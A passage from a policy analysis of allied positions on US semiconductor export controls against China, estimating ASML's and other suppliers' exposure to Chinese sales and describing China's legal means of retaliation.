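In its latest assessment, the Dutch military intelligence service, MIVD, lists AI, quantum technology and biotechnology as China's priorities for gaining a military edge, and judges that China has probably caught up with the United States in offensive cyber capabilities. The general intelligence service, AIVD (2026), writes in its annual report that the Chinese threat is broadening and deepening, and that the Netherlands and its allies probably detect and repel only a small part of China's cyberattacks in time. According to Meijer,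 AIVD has long called China the largest threat to Dutch economic security. China denies that it threatens Western countries or breaks the law to advance its economic interests.

Some of what alarms the Dutch about China has little to do with chips. MIVD stresses that Chinese support helps Russia fight in Ukraine. AIVD devotes much of its chapter on China to hacking, the recruitment of Western researchers and the use of economic dependence as a weapon. Export controls on lithography would do little about any of these, so a Dutch official who read both reports could raise D sharply without changing s.

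The reports also contain some evidence that withholding technology from China has limits. AIVD notes that DeepSeek matched the most advanced Western AI programs with less advanced chips. MIVD reports that China is making significant progress with its own machines for producing weapons technology, which contain fewer and fewer Western parts. Neither observation is decisive. DeepSeek used chips that the 2022 rules still allowed, so its success is better evidence that those rules were weak than that strict ones would fail. MIVD's finding concerns weapons-making machines in general, so it is weak evidence about lithography, where Chinese firms remain far behind.

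The current Dutch government accepts part of the American case. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told reporters in Washington in June 2026 that the two countries shared the goal of keeping sensitive technology out of dangerous hands. Reuters reported that the two governments had agreed to stop ASML from selling its most advanced tools to China but disagreed about whether it could sell and service some less advanced ones. On the same visit, Sjoerdsma signed up to Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. He was also lobbying against the MATCH Act that week (Gore-Langton 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

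Sjoerdsma also thinks the existing Dutch checks are good enough, and called them "extremely robust" a few days before the trip, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma heeft vertrouwen in toezicht op export chiptechnologie* (2026). In December 2025, however, the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur reported that ASML had supplied a component to a Chinese military institute. ASML replied that the items on Nieuwsuur's list were older, generic parts that needed no licence, and that judging national security was a job for governments. According to Techzine, the foreign ministry called exports to China's defence industry undesirable, but not all high-tech goods require a licence. The checks may well work as designed and still allow sales that the ministry considers undesirable.

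In the autumn the argument turned to who should decide on export controls. The Dutch government told parliament in 2026 that national security considerations are decisive in export control and that each country decides for itself which measures it needs. Sjoerdsma told MPs on 26 November that the MATCH Act went "way too far" and that Europe could not afford to fall behind in semiconductors (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The next day ten MPs submitted a motion that called the bill a potential danger to Dutch and European security interests, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Roundup* (2026). On this view a strong ASML is a security asset, and D includes the harm that an ally can do as well as the harm from China.

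### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan's government describes China as a threat more openly than the Dutch government does. Its National Security Strategy of December 2022 called China the greatest strategic challenge Japan had ever faced, and its later defence white papers have repeated that assessment. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi went further in November 2025, telling parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Such a threat is one of the legal conditions for Japan to use force in support of an ally. Her government aims to revise the strategy by the end of 2026.

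The US controls of October 2022 came as a shock in Tokyo, for reasons the political scientist Kazuto Suzuki explains in Allen's collection. Japanese debate about China's military centred on Taiwan and the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. People in Japan largely saw China's military improvement as an inevitable result of its technological progress, and rarely connected it with the semiconductor industry. They also thought of export controls as a way to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but the United States was now using them to hold back one country's industry.

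Japan had its own reason to doubt that export controls work. During a dispute with South Korea in 2019, it tightened controls on hydrogen fluoride and two other materials that Korean chipmakers needed. Suzuki writes that Japanese exports fell and South Korea built up its own production. Many in Japan expected American controls to have the same effect on China. According to Park, whether Japan should adopt its own controls was also controversial in Tokyo, because some policymakers and business leaders feared angering China and losing Chinese customers. Japan still adopted them in 2023, after more than six months of talks.

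South Korea faces a more immediate threat from North Korea than from China. Its defence ministry's white paper of early 2023 called the North Korean regime and army an enemy but did not describe China that way. China is also North Korea's main economic partner, so South Korean governments want Beijing's help, or at least its restraint, in dealing with Pyongyang. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, has tried to improve relations with China while keeping the American alliance. A South Korean government could therefore see China as a serious long-term danger and still think that provoking it makes South Korea less safe.

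Trade has the same effect. China and Hong Kong took about 60% of South Korea's chip exports when Yeon was writing in 2023. He defines economic security as protection against external economic threats and describes tighter US sanctions on China as a major risk to South Korea's chip industry. By that definition, the United States is one of those threats, because its rules can stop Samsung or SK Hynix from upgrading a factory in China. Yeon still wants more coordination with the United States on export controls, as long as it is done quietly.

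Taiwan is the government most exposed to China, which claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. The Dutch military intelligence service, MIVD, reports that China held two large exercises around Taiwan in 2025 and that Chinese aircraft entered the island's air defence zone more often than in 2024. In March 2025, President Lai Ching-te called China a "foreign hostile force". According to CSIS, Taiwan was quick to support the October 2022 US controls and publicly promised to help enforce them.

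Even so, denying chips to China carries a risk for Taiwan that it doesn't carry for the United States. Many Taiwanese believe that a "silicon shield" protects them, because a war would cut off chips that China's own economy needs and so China would hesitate to attack. The less Taiwan sells to China, the weaker this deterrent becomes. Withholding TSMC's chips keeps them from the Chinese military, but it also removes a reason for China to keep TSMC's factories intact. No one knows how much the shield ever deterred Beijing, and the American interest in protecting those factories may matter more. But the argument shows why even a government in Taiwan's position could doubt that delaying China by some months would make its country safer.

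### Germany and the European Union

For decades German governments followed *Wandel durch Handel*, or "change through trade", which held that commerce would gradually make authoritarian countries more open. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 discredited this idea, since years of buying Russian gas had not made Russia more open. In July 2023 the government of Olaf Scholz published Germany's first China strategy, which described China as a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival and called for less dependence on China.

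Germany's China strategy made AI chips more central to German thinking. According to the German chapter of Allen's collection, the government promised, apparently for the first time, to take military-civil fusion into account in export controls. It also wanted control lists to reflect the "longer-term security risks" of exporting new key technologies. Controls limited to direct military uses would miss most chipmaking equipment, so this was a significant change in how Germany might judge such exports.

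The October 2022 rules attracted almost no political attention in Germany. Parliament held no hearings on them, industry associations stayed quiet, and few German companies lost business. German officials did notice the Dutch controls that followed, and attributed them mainly to American pressure. They concluded that European countries needed to coordinate better so that no single one could be pressured so easily.

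Friedrich Merz's coalition, in office since May 2025, said in its founding agreement that China's actions had made systemic rivalry more prominent, and promised to revise Germany's China strategy to reduce risk. It also wants to keep trading with China where it can. German policy has become warier of China without adopting the American aim of widening a lead in AI. A government worried mainly about dependence will probably put more effort into finding other suppliers than into denying China equipment.

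Since 2019 the EU has described China as a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival. In 2023 the European Commission named advanced semiconductors and AI among four technologies that most urgently needed a joint risk assessment. But member states remain responsible for national security, so the Commission can describe a threat more easily than it can decide how to respond. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, said in early 2023 that Europe could not let China have the most advanced technologies, including chips and AI. He saw "a very strong alignment" with the United States on this aim but said the two might differ on methods, according to CSIS.

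The alignment has come under strain over methods. When the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December 2026, President Macron said that Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure. Macron did not name Washington, according to Chen (2026) in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, published by the Chinese state-run Global Times.

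### Security or sales?

Some people in allied countries suspect that American controls protect American companies as well as American security. Femke Zeedijk, a Dutch MP, told Reuters in February 2024 that she did not deny the security issues behind the revocation of an ASML licence, but that people perceived "economic reasons" too. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said later that year that the restrictions were becoming more economically motivated. Suzuki writes that people in Japan had seen the first Trump administration's tariffs on China as a way to please hardliners or save jobs in the United States.

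The suspicion has some basis. After October 2022, American toolmakers complained that Japanese and Dutch competitors were profiting unfairly from the new rules. CSIS warned that if Dutch and Japanese companies had the Chinese market to themselves, they might find it worthwhile to develop replacements for American machines and compete with American firms worldwide. An allied promise not to backfill lost American sales therefore protects American market share, even if the officials who asked for it care only about Chinese weapons.

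The United States replies that it imposed controls and bore the costs before its allies did. According to CSIS, Washington wanted to prove that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself. This seems to have worked in Japan, at least for a time. Suzuki reports that the Biden administration's willingness to hurt its own industry convinced Japanese observers that it was serious about security.

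Who gains from each control is a rough test of the security and commercial explanations. A ban on ASML's lithography sales wins no orders for American toolmakers, which fits the security explanation better. In etching and deposition, a ban on Tokyo Electron's sales protects Lam and Applied Materials from a rival. Restricting the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC helps Micron, which competes with both, regardless of which country's machines they lose. In these cases, security and commercial motives would lead to the same policy, so the policy alone doesn't show which motive officials acted on.

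Commercial interests may also shape the Dutch position. In its answers on the MATCH Act, the Dutch government first objected to American control over Dutch exports, then warned that such broad measures could significantly reduce chip companies' revenue and weaken their market position. A government has a reason to conclude that a sale is safe when its country's most valuable company depends on it. That doesn't make the Dutch conclusion wrong, just as Micron's interests don't make the American one wrong, but it is a good reason to want evidence that outsiders can check.

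### Why secret evidence persuades so few people

Outsiders can rarely check the best evidence, because intelligence services collected it secretly. When a service shares a report with a foreign government, it normally forbids that government to pass it on, because details could reveal a source inside a Chinese company or a way of intercepting messages. Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte could read the American intelligence report in 2019, but he could not have shown it to parliament without American consent.

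The Dutch government gave no reasons for its decision on EUV that year. When it announced controls on the most advanced DUV machines in 2023, it cited only "national security grounds" and certain advanced military applications, according to 9DASHLINE's *ASML, China, and Dutch national security interests*. Zeedijk accepted that the licensing decision might be right, but complained about the lack of explanation and wanted to be better informed. When officials will not give their reasons, MPs tend to supply obvious ones of their own, such as commercial rivalry.

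Secrecy can also leave basic factual questions unsettled. In 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's leaders he was concerned that one of its EUV machines might have reached China. ASML told Reuters that it had never shipped an EUV machine there, or any part specially designed for one. Both could be telling the truth, since a machine could have reached China through a third party. But nobody has published evidence that this happened, and it is hard to believe without any, because an EUV machine is enormous and needs constant support from ASML.

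A company that loses an export licence can challenge the decision in court, where the government has to defend it. Dutch administrative law allows a judge to read documents that the company may not see, but the judge can rely on them only if the company agrees. The EU's highest court set a demanding standard in 2013 in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen over alleged links to terrorism. The court accepted that some evidence might have to stay secret, but it upheld the cancellation of the freeze because the authorities had produced no evidence for their allegations. Kadi's case concerned sanctions, and courts may give governments more room on export licences. Even so, a ministry's lawyers will feel safer defending a refusal based on public material, such as the procurement documents that the Wall Street Journal found, than one based on an American report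 they cannot produce.

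## What each supplier country sells and what it could lose

The cost of a control is easier to check than the threat that motivates it, because listed companies publish their sales and profits. The most visible part of that cost, π in the inequality, is the profit a country's firms lose on existing sales to China. This loss depends on how much they sell there, how much they earn on each sale and whether other customers would buy the goods instead.

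### The Netherlands

ASML cannot sell EUV machines to China, so a stricter control would affect its DUV machines and its servicing. In the *Strategic report* section of its 2025 annual report, ASML names Canon and Nikon as its main DUV rivals and says a weak yen helps them compete on price.

China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's total net sales in 2025, down from 36.1% in 2024, according to ASML. Those sales include servicing and upgrades as well as machines. For machines alone, China's share was 33%, according to an ASML presentation that TrendForce cites. CSIS puts China's share of 2025 revenue at 27%, which matches neither ASML figure, so 29.1% is the figure to use for all revenue.

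The two ASML percentages also allow a rough estimate of its income from servicing and upgrades in China. According to ASML's *Financial performance*, also from the annual report, the company sold €24.5 billion of machines in 2025 and €8.2 billion of servicing and upgrades. China therefore spent about €9.5 billion with ASML, including about €8.1 billion on machines. The remaining €1.4 billion or so went on servicing and upgrades, roughly a sixth of ASML's worldwide income from them. This is lower than China's share of machine sales, probably because much of the servicing and upgrade income comes from EUV machines.

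On these figures, a ban on servicing alone would cost ASML far less than a ban on new machines, although it might reduce China's output more in the short run. The difference in cost would be smaller in practice, because a factory that cannot get a machine repaired has less reason to buy another.

ASML's sales to China are falling much more slowly than China's share of its total sales. Early in 2026, when ASML expected total sales of €34–39 billion for the year, its finance chief predicted that China would provide about 20%, which implied roughly €7.3 billion. By October the company expected €44–45 billion in total, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高* (2026), and still about 20% from China. That implies sales there of €8.9 billion, only about 13% less than two years earlier, even though China's share will have fallen by almost half.

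The other Dutch toolmaker, ASM, has American and Japanese competitors for some of its deposition tools, so the Dutch government has much less power over deposition than over lithography.

### Japan

Japan sells a wider range of equipment than the Netherlands but has no monopoly comparable to the Dutch one in EUV lithography. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, expects China's share of its revenue to fall. Its finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, said equipment for advanced chips would rise to nearly 40% of sales by the 2026 financial year, offsetting the decline in China, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025).

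Japan and the United States share a chokepoint in cryogenic etching, which cuts deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures and is useful for memory chips. Japan's Tokyo Electron and the American company Lam dominate the technology. The MATCH Act, as introduced in April 2026, would have banned sales of cryogenic etching tools to all of China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, its sponsors dropped that ban from a revised draft later that month.

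Immersion DUV was then the only equipment left under the bill's countrywide ban, and no American company makes it, so ASML and Nikon would bear the ban's whole direct cost. The change makes Dutch and Japanese suspicions of commercial motives harder to dispel. It doesn't prove that the sponsors were protecting Lam, since existing US rules already restrict cryogenic tools for advanced factories, and the bill's other restrictions would reduce American toolmakers' sales too.

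Nikon's interests differ from Tokyo Electron's. Nikon has lost ground to ASML in lithography, so a ban that applied only to Dutch machines would give it a chance to win sales in China. Under a joint ban, it would lose both that chance and its existing sales there. Canon also makes DUV machines, but they are older types that matter less to the dispute over advanced chips.

Screen, another Japanese firm, makes machines that clean wafers. These are easier to replace than lithography machines, because Chinese toolmakers already sell competing ones.

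Japan also supplies materials such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print patterns on. A factory can run a machine for years after the seller stops shipping new ones, but it uses up materials every day, so cutting off materials would disrupt production sooner. Japan would also lose regular sales, and the buyer would have an urgent reason to find or develop another source, as South Korea did after Japan restricted exports to it in 2019.

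### South Korea and Taiwan

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so if the United States and South Korea jointly restrict its export, China is left with the older chips its own producers make. South Korea could in principle lose a great deal, since most of its chip exports in 2023 went to China and Hong Kong, but few of those chips resembled HBM.

The memory shortage has also reduced the immediate cost of controls on HBM. CSIS expects data centres to account for 70% of world demand for memory chips in 2026, and the largest cloud companies have signed long-term contracts to secure supplies. A Korean firm barred from selling HBM to a Chinese buyer can probably sell the same output elsewhere. It is more likely to lose business later, if Chinese memory makers use the protected market to become serious competitors.

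Taiwan's TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs, so when Washington stops Nvidia from selling a processor to China, TSMC loses the orders to make it. Some of that work comes back when Washington allows sales of the H200. These losses matter less in 2026 than they otherwise might, because TSMC has struggled to package chips fast enough to meet demand from other customers.

TSMC would be very hard to replace as a maker of the most advanced chips. But Taiwan's decisions about these chips closely follow American ones, because most of the designers are American and US rules already cover their products. Taiwan has more say over which Chinese designs TSMC may manufacture and how carefully the company checks who the real customer is.

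### Germany

Germany's two important firms in this trade, Zeiss and Trumpf, sell mainly to ASML. ASML says Zeiss's semiconductor division is its only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optical parts, and that ASML would effectively cease to do business if Zeiss stopped supplying them for a long time. Germany could therefore, in principle, stop ASML's production as completely as the Netherlands could stop the company's exports.

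Germany has a stake in a Dutch decision because Zeiss sells fewer sets of optics if ASML sells fewer machines. Zeiss warned that the US measures would disproportionately burden European technology companies, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. Germany was also among the countries that backed Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November.

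Zeiss may be overstating its own immediate risk. ASML writes that Zeiss's production capacity limits how many lithography machines ASML can make. While that is so, the optics for a machine that ASML cannot sell in China can go to another waiting customer. Zeiss would lose more if the ban came during a slump, or if it had just expanded its factories to meet demand that included China.

### The United States, for comparison

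American toolmakers still sell a lot in China, though China's share of Applied Materials' revenue has fallen from nearly 40% to the mid-20s, according to TrendForce.

Controls explain part of this fall. Applied Materials estimated that US restrictions had closed off roughly 10% of the Chinese market to it in its 2024 financial year and more than double that in 2025. Its chief executive, Gary Dickerson, complained that foreign competitors could still sell to customers it had lost, including memory makers. Yet the company's total revenue rose 4% in 2025, to $28.37 billion, which is some evidence that a big toolmaker can withstand a partial ban while demand elsewhere is strong.

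The table brings the countries together. The percentages are shares of each company's total revenue unless it states otherwise.

| Country | Firms | What they sell | Who could replace them | Exposure to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | ASML | EUV and DUV lithography | Nobody in EUV; Nikon in immersion DUV | 29.1% in 2025; about 20% expected in 2026 |
| Netherlands | ASM | Specialised deposition tools | American and Japanese toolmakers, for some uses | Direct sales of tools |
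| Japan | Tokyo Electron | Deposition and etching tools | Lam, Applied Materials and, increasingly, Chinese firms | Over 40% in the 2025 financial year; about 35% expected in the next |
| Japan | Nikon, Canon | DUV lithography | ASML | Nikon's immersion machines fall under the MATCH Act's countrywide ban |
| Japan | Screen and materials makers | Cleaning tools; photoresist and other materials | Chinese firms, for some cleaning tools | Direct sales of tools and materials |
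| South Korea | Samsung, SK Hynix | Memory, including HBM | Micron; Chinese firms in older memory | China and Hong Kong took about 60% of national chip exports in 2023; both firms also have factories in China |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Chips made to customers' designs | Very hard to replace for the most advanced chips | Partly indirect, through American designers' sales |
| Germany | Zeiss, Trumpf | Optics and lasers for ASML | Nobody at present | Mainly indirect, through ASML |
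| United States | Applied Materials | Deposition, etching and other tools | Lam, Tokyo Electron and, increasingly, Chinese firms | Mid-20s, down from nearly 40% |
| United States | Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together | Most kinds of tools except lithography | Japanese and Chinese firms, depending on the tool | Nearly $19 billion in their 2025 financial years |

### What losing China would cost ASML

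ASML publishes enough about its finances to allow a rough estimate. The operating profit it would lose in a year is

L = S × c × f × m × (1 − r)

Here S is total sales, c is China's share of them, and f is the fraction of sales to China that the control stops. The gross margin, m, is the share of the sale price left after the cost of making the product, and r is the fraction of lost sales that sales to other customers replace.

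Take ASML's 2025 accounts and assume the worst case, in which all sales to China stop (f = 1) and nobody else buys the machines (r = 0). Assume also that Chinese sales earn ASML's average gross margin of 52.8% and that the company does not cut its other spending. Then

L = €32.7 billion × 0.291 × 1 × 0.528 × 1 ≈ €5.0 billion

ASML's operating profit would fall by 44%, from €11.3 billion to €6.3 billion. Its current research budget of €4.7 billion would take up about 20% of sales, up from 14.4%. To keep research at 14.4% of its smaller sales, the company would have to cut the budget by about €1.4 billion, or 29%.

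ASML could absorb the lost profit without cutting research. The loss comes to about €4.1 billion after tax, less than half of the €8.5 billion ASML returned to shareholders in 2025 through dividends and share buybacks. Research on DUV might still shrink, because China buys so many of those machines that new models would have fewer potential customers without it.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. ASML does not publish its margin on Chinese sales. If that margin were 60%, the loss would be €5.7 billion, about half of operating profit. If the control stopped only half of the Chinese sales and other customers replaced half of the lost sales, the loss at the average margin would be about €1.3 billion, or 11% of operating profit.

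Growth outside China has also reduced the share of profit ASML would lose in the worst case. With €44.5 billion of sales in 2026, 20% of them from China, and a gross margin of 56%, L is again about €5.0 billion. ASML expected to spend about €1.5 billion on research and administration in the first quarter. If it spent at that rate all year, its operating profit would be about €19 billion, and losing its sales to China would cut that by 26% instead of 44%.

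In practice, r matters most, and in late 2026 it is probably high. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reported that ASML had been preparing to expand its capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% the year after. The company now thinks this expansion, which covers immersion DUV as well as EUV, will not be enough. ASML's customers generally expect shortages to last until at least 2028, according to 金融界.

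However, other buyers would not take every machine meant for China. Chinese factories buy many older DUV models, and ASML's DUV business outside China was slightly weaker in 2025 than the company had expected. Demand now exceeds ASML's capacity, but part of that excess comes from China and would disappear under a ban.

Joining a control therefore costs the Netherlands least during a boom, when π is small. But a law passed in a boom would still apply in the next slump, when ASML would badly need orders from its Chinese customers. Dutch ministers will underestimate the cost if they consider only this year's results, and overestimate it if they rely on the worst case.

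### Why a narrow niche cuts both ways

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines gives the Netherlands influence that few countries of its size have. The Dutch government can decide whether China gets the machines, so American presidents and cabinet members negotiate with it directly.

Because of the same specialisation, a single company bears most of the cost of a Dutch control. ASML's Dutch factories are close together in the south of the country, in Veldhoven, Eindhoven and Oirschot, and the company has grown so fast there that it now invests in housing to ease the strain. Xinhua reported that Nicole Maes, a Dutch MP, called the MATCH Act "disastrous for ASML, and therefore also for the Dutch economy". The worked example suggests that "disastrous" is too strong while demand lasts, but a long fall in orders would affect thousands of jobs and many local suppliers at once.

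The American economy is roughly twenty times as large as the Dutch one, and its equipment sales come from several big companies. A loss of €5 billion would matter to their shareholders but hardly to the country. The same loss would matter more to the Dutch economy, even if the two governments agreed completely about China. But nearly all of the Dutch loss would fall on one company, so it would be easy to identify whom to compensate.

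Giving up sales to China would also make ASML more dependent on Taiwan and South Korea, which provided 25.5% and 25.0% of its sales in 2025. Without China, the two would have provided 71% of the remaining sales. ASML lists tensions over Taiwan and with North Korea among its risks. Sales to China give it some protection against a crisis elsewhere, but little against a war over Taiwan, when ASML would probably lose both the Chinese and Taiwanese markets.

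Influence based on a monopoly is also hard to use repeatedly. The Netherlands has this influence as long as other governments fear or hope that it might change its export policy. Once it permanently refuses to sell a product to a buyer, it has little left to bargain with on that product, and the buyer has a strong reason to develop a replacement. ASML already names companies "driven by the ambition of self-sufficiency" among its new competitors.

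### South Korean factories in China

South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix sell chips to China and also make memory chips there with foreign machines. Controls on equipment for China can therefore stop these allied companies from equipping their own factories, a problem the Netherlands does not have.

US equipment controls depend partly on what a factory makes. According to Tom's Hardware, they treat DRAM, the working memory of computers, as advanced below 18 nanometres, and NAND, which stores data when the power is off, as advanced at 128 layers or more. A Korean-owned factory in China that meets either threshold raises the same technical concern as a Chinese-owned one. Washington therefore has to choose between treating the two alike, which harms an ally, and exempting the Korean-owned factory, which leaves advanced production in China.

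The waivers that allow Samsung and SK Hynix to import foreign DUV machines last only one year. CSIS, which reports them, does not specify which government granted them. The United States or the Netherlands can block a machine's export, and China can press the firms to buy a Chinese one under its reported rule on domestic equipment.

One year is a short time in this industry, where some of ASML's customers are already talking to it about orders for 2029 and 2030. Suppose a factory upgrade pays off only if the firm gets permission three years in a row. If the chance each year is 90%, the chance of getting all three is about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A careful company might keep its existing lines running but build the next generation in South Korea.

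That outcome may suit Washington, since it slowly moves advanced production out of China without closing any factory. It suits South Korea less well, because Samsung and SK Hynix have already paid for their factories in China, which lose value if the firms cannot modernise them. Their Chinese competitors, CXMT and YMTC, would also gain if they kept buying new machines while the Korean plants became outdated.

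According to Tom's Hardware, the MATCH Act's ban on immersion DUV lithography machines covers any destination in China, regardless of the customer. Unless the final law or the US government makes an exception, the ban would apply to South Korean companies' factories there. But the bill would also help Samsung and SK Hynix, because it places special restrictions on five Chinese companies, including their rivals CXMT and YMTC. A South Korean government could therefore support strict end-user controls on Chinese memory makers while opposing a countrywide control on machines.

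### Would cutting off CXMT and YMTC worsen the memory shortage?

CSIS warns that memory prices would rise if CXMT, which makes DRAM, and YMTC, which makes NAND, were cut off from ASML's new machines and servicing. Prices had already risen about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and CSIS writes that the shortage could last well into the 2030s. It also expects a ban to make it harder for the United States and Europe to expand AI.

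Any loss of Chinese output would almost certainly raise prices in the short run, because other factories are already running near their limits and world supply would fall. The percentage rise in price is roughly the percentage fall in supply divided by the price elasticity of demand, which measures how much less people buy when prices rise.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that CXMT and YMTC make 10% of the world's memory and a ban cuts their output by 25%. World supply then falls by 2.5%. If buyers reduce their purchases by 0.25% for each 1% rise in price, prices rise by about 10%. That would hurt buyers, but it is much less than the increase that AI demand had already caused in a single quarter.

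Supporters of a ban can also reply that machines are scarce. If ASML cannot meet all its orders, an immersion machine not sold to CXMT can make memory at Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron instead. A ban on new sales would then affect where the next memory factories are more than how much memory the world produces. Those companies would only partly replace CXMT's lost output, because they also need buildings, trained staff and the rest of the equipment before they can use an extra machine.

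The stockpiles weaken the warning further. If CXMT and YMTC have enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, a ban on sales would barely reduce their output in 2027, but might reduce it more around 2030.

A ban on servicing, unlike a ban on sales, would reduce production from machines already in use, and ASML could not make up for that by sending new machines to other customers. CSIS's warning is therefore much more convincing about servicing than about sales. According to Tom's Hardware, the sponsors of the MATCH Act softened the servicing restrictions in their April revision. That would have reduced both the danger to memory supply and the pressure on China.

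CSIS may also exaggerate the effect on AI. By its own account, the largest cloud companies have contracts that guarantee them priority at premium but stable prices. Chinese producers still lag in HBM, so they matter to Western AI data centres mainly because CXMT's sales of ordinary memory let other manufacturers devote more of their factories to HBM. If Chinese output fell, phone and computer makers without such contracts would probably be affected first, and smaller AI companies might be too.

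Supporters of a ban also argue against waiting for the shortage to end before restricting CXMT. HBM is one of the main obstacles to China's production of AI chips, and CXMT's progress in ordinary DRAM gives it experience that it can use to make HBM. The shortage could last until 2028 or later, and by then CXMT would have more factories and better Chinese tools to put in them. Restrictions would then delay China less, but the allies would lose the same sales.

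The shortage also changes who loses from an export control. ASML can more easily replace a Chinese order when every other chipmaker wants machines, so it loses little. But a shortage is also when losing Chinese memory would hurt phone makers, computer buyers and smaller data centres most. An allied government that counts only its toolmakers' losses will miss this harm, much of which falls on people in countries that make no chip equipment.

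## China's legal and economic means of retaliation

An ally that joins a control also risks retaliation from China, which may harm it more than the lost sales. This risk is p × R in the inequality, where p is the chance of retaliation and R is the damage. Both have probably risen since 2019. China has passed laws to punish foreign companies and officials who restrict trade with it, and it now requires licences to export several minerals that other countries struggle to get elsewhere.

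### Laws against foreign companies and officials

In May 2019, about two weeks after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, China announced its own Unreliable Entity List. The commerce ministry's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020) allow China to list a foreign company for endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or for suspending normal business with a Chinese company in breach of "normal market transaction principles". China may then bar the company from trading with or investing in China, refuse entry to its staff and fine it. The US Entity List mainly limits what a foreign company can buy, while the Chinese list can also stop it from selling to customers in China.

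A toolmaker that stops deliveries because of an export control has arguably suspended normal business, which is a ground for placing it on China's unreliable entity list. It would have some defence, because officials must consider whether it followed internationally accepted trade rules. China has often used the list in other disputes. In February 2025 it listed PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, for allegedly discriminating against products from Xinjiang, according to *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, a note by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. In October 2025 it added TechInsights, the research firm that had found SMIC's 7-nanometre chips.

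China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 resembles US Treasury sanctions. According to China Justice Observer's *Anti-foreign Sanctions Law of China(2021)* (2021), China can act against anyone who took part, even indirectly, in drafting, deciding or carrying out a "discriminatory" measure. It can refuse them visas, freeze their property in China and forbid people there to deal with them. In principle, the law could apply to a Dutch minister who signed a licensing rule as well as the company that obeyed it.

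The law also lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out such a measure against them. Foreign companies already risk liability in Chinese courts. Zhong Lun cites a recent Nanjing case in which a Chinese company recovered more than 80 million yuan (about $12 million) from a foreign partner that had stopped paying because of a third country's sanctions.

In April 2026 China issued two further regulations, the first of which concerns supply chains. Article 14, in Zhong Lun's translation, allows China to restrict trade with a country that adopts discriminatory measures against it, or to impose "special fees". These fees resemble the tariffs the United States uses against trade practices it considers unfair. Article 15 targets foreign companies that substantially harm Chinese supply chains, or threaten to, by interrupting normal transactions or discriminating. Everyone in China, including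 foreign companies' own subsidiaries, must carry out the resulting penalties.

The second regulation covers "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction", meaning foreign laws that, in China's view, reach too far beyond the country that passed them. Once the justice ministry identifies such a law, nobody may help carry it out. Debevoise's *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) explains that China can put foreigners who implement or "promote" these laws on a new Malicious Entity List, and that "promote" seems to cover lobbying. The nearest American equivalent is probably the anti-boycott rules, which forbid American companies to join foreign boycotts that the US government does not support.

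An ally's legal exposure may therefore depend on whether a control comes from its own law or from US law. If the Dutch government passed its own ban on exports from the Netherlands, China would find it hard to apply its regulation on extraterritorial laws and would have to rely on its supply-chain regulation. If ASML stopped the same exports because the MATCH Act applied US rules to it, China could use both. This distinction offers limited protection, since China's criteria for judging a measure unlawful include unspecified "other factors". It is also unclear how strictly China will enforce either regulation. Debevoise notes that China has used its older sanctions law and the Unreliable Entity List relatively rarely.

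### Export controls on the American model

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, gave it most of the tools that BIS has. Exporters need a licence for listed items, and for unlisted ones if they know or should know that the export could endanger China's security or interests, according to the official translation in China Justice Observer's *Export Control Law of China (2020)* (2020). Article 10 lets the government ban exports of an item to one country, organisation or person. Article 48 lets China retaliate against any country that harms it by "abusing export control measures". China has also aimed export bans at single companies. In October 2025, it stopped Dutch chipmaker Nexperia's Chinese factory from shipping its products abroad.

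A regulation on dual-use items, in effect since December 2024, filled in the details. According to CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026), a full translation, it sets up two lists of foreign buyers. The watchlist, much like BIS's Unverified List, covers buyers whose use of Chinese goods the ministry could not verify. The control list, which resembles the Entity List, covers buyers who broke their promises about end use or who may endanger China's security. Chinese exporters need special permission to sell the relevant dual-use items to buyers on the control list.

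Article 49 of the regulation extends to goods made outside China. If a foreign product contains specified Chinese dual-use items, or if its maker used specified Chinese technology, the ministry may require a licence before anyone ships it to certain countries or buyers. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, likens this to the Foreign Direct Product Rule and the American de minimis rule, which covers foreign goods with more than a set share of American content, and suggests that the two rules inspired the Chinese one. Because Article 49 only says that the ministry "may" require a licence, a foreign company cannot tell from the regulation alone whether it needs one.

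### How a mineral licence becomes leverage

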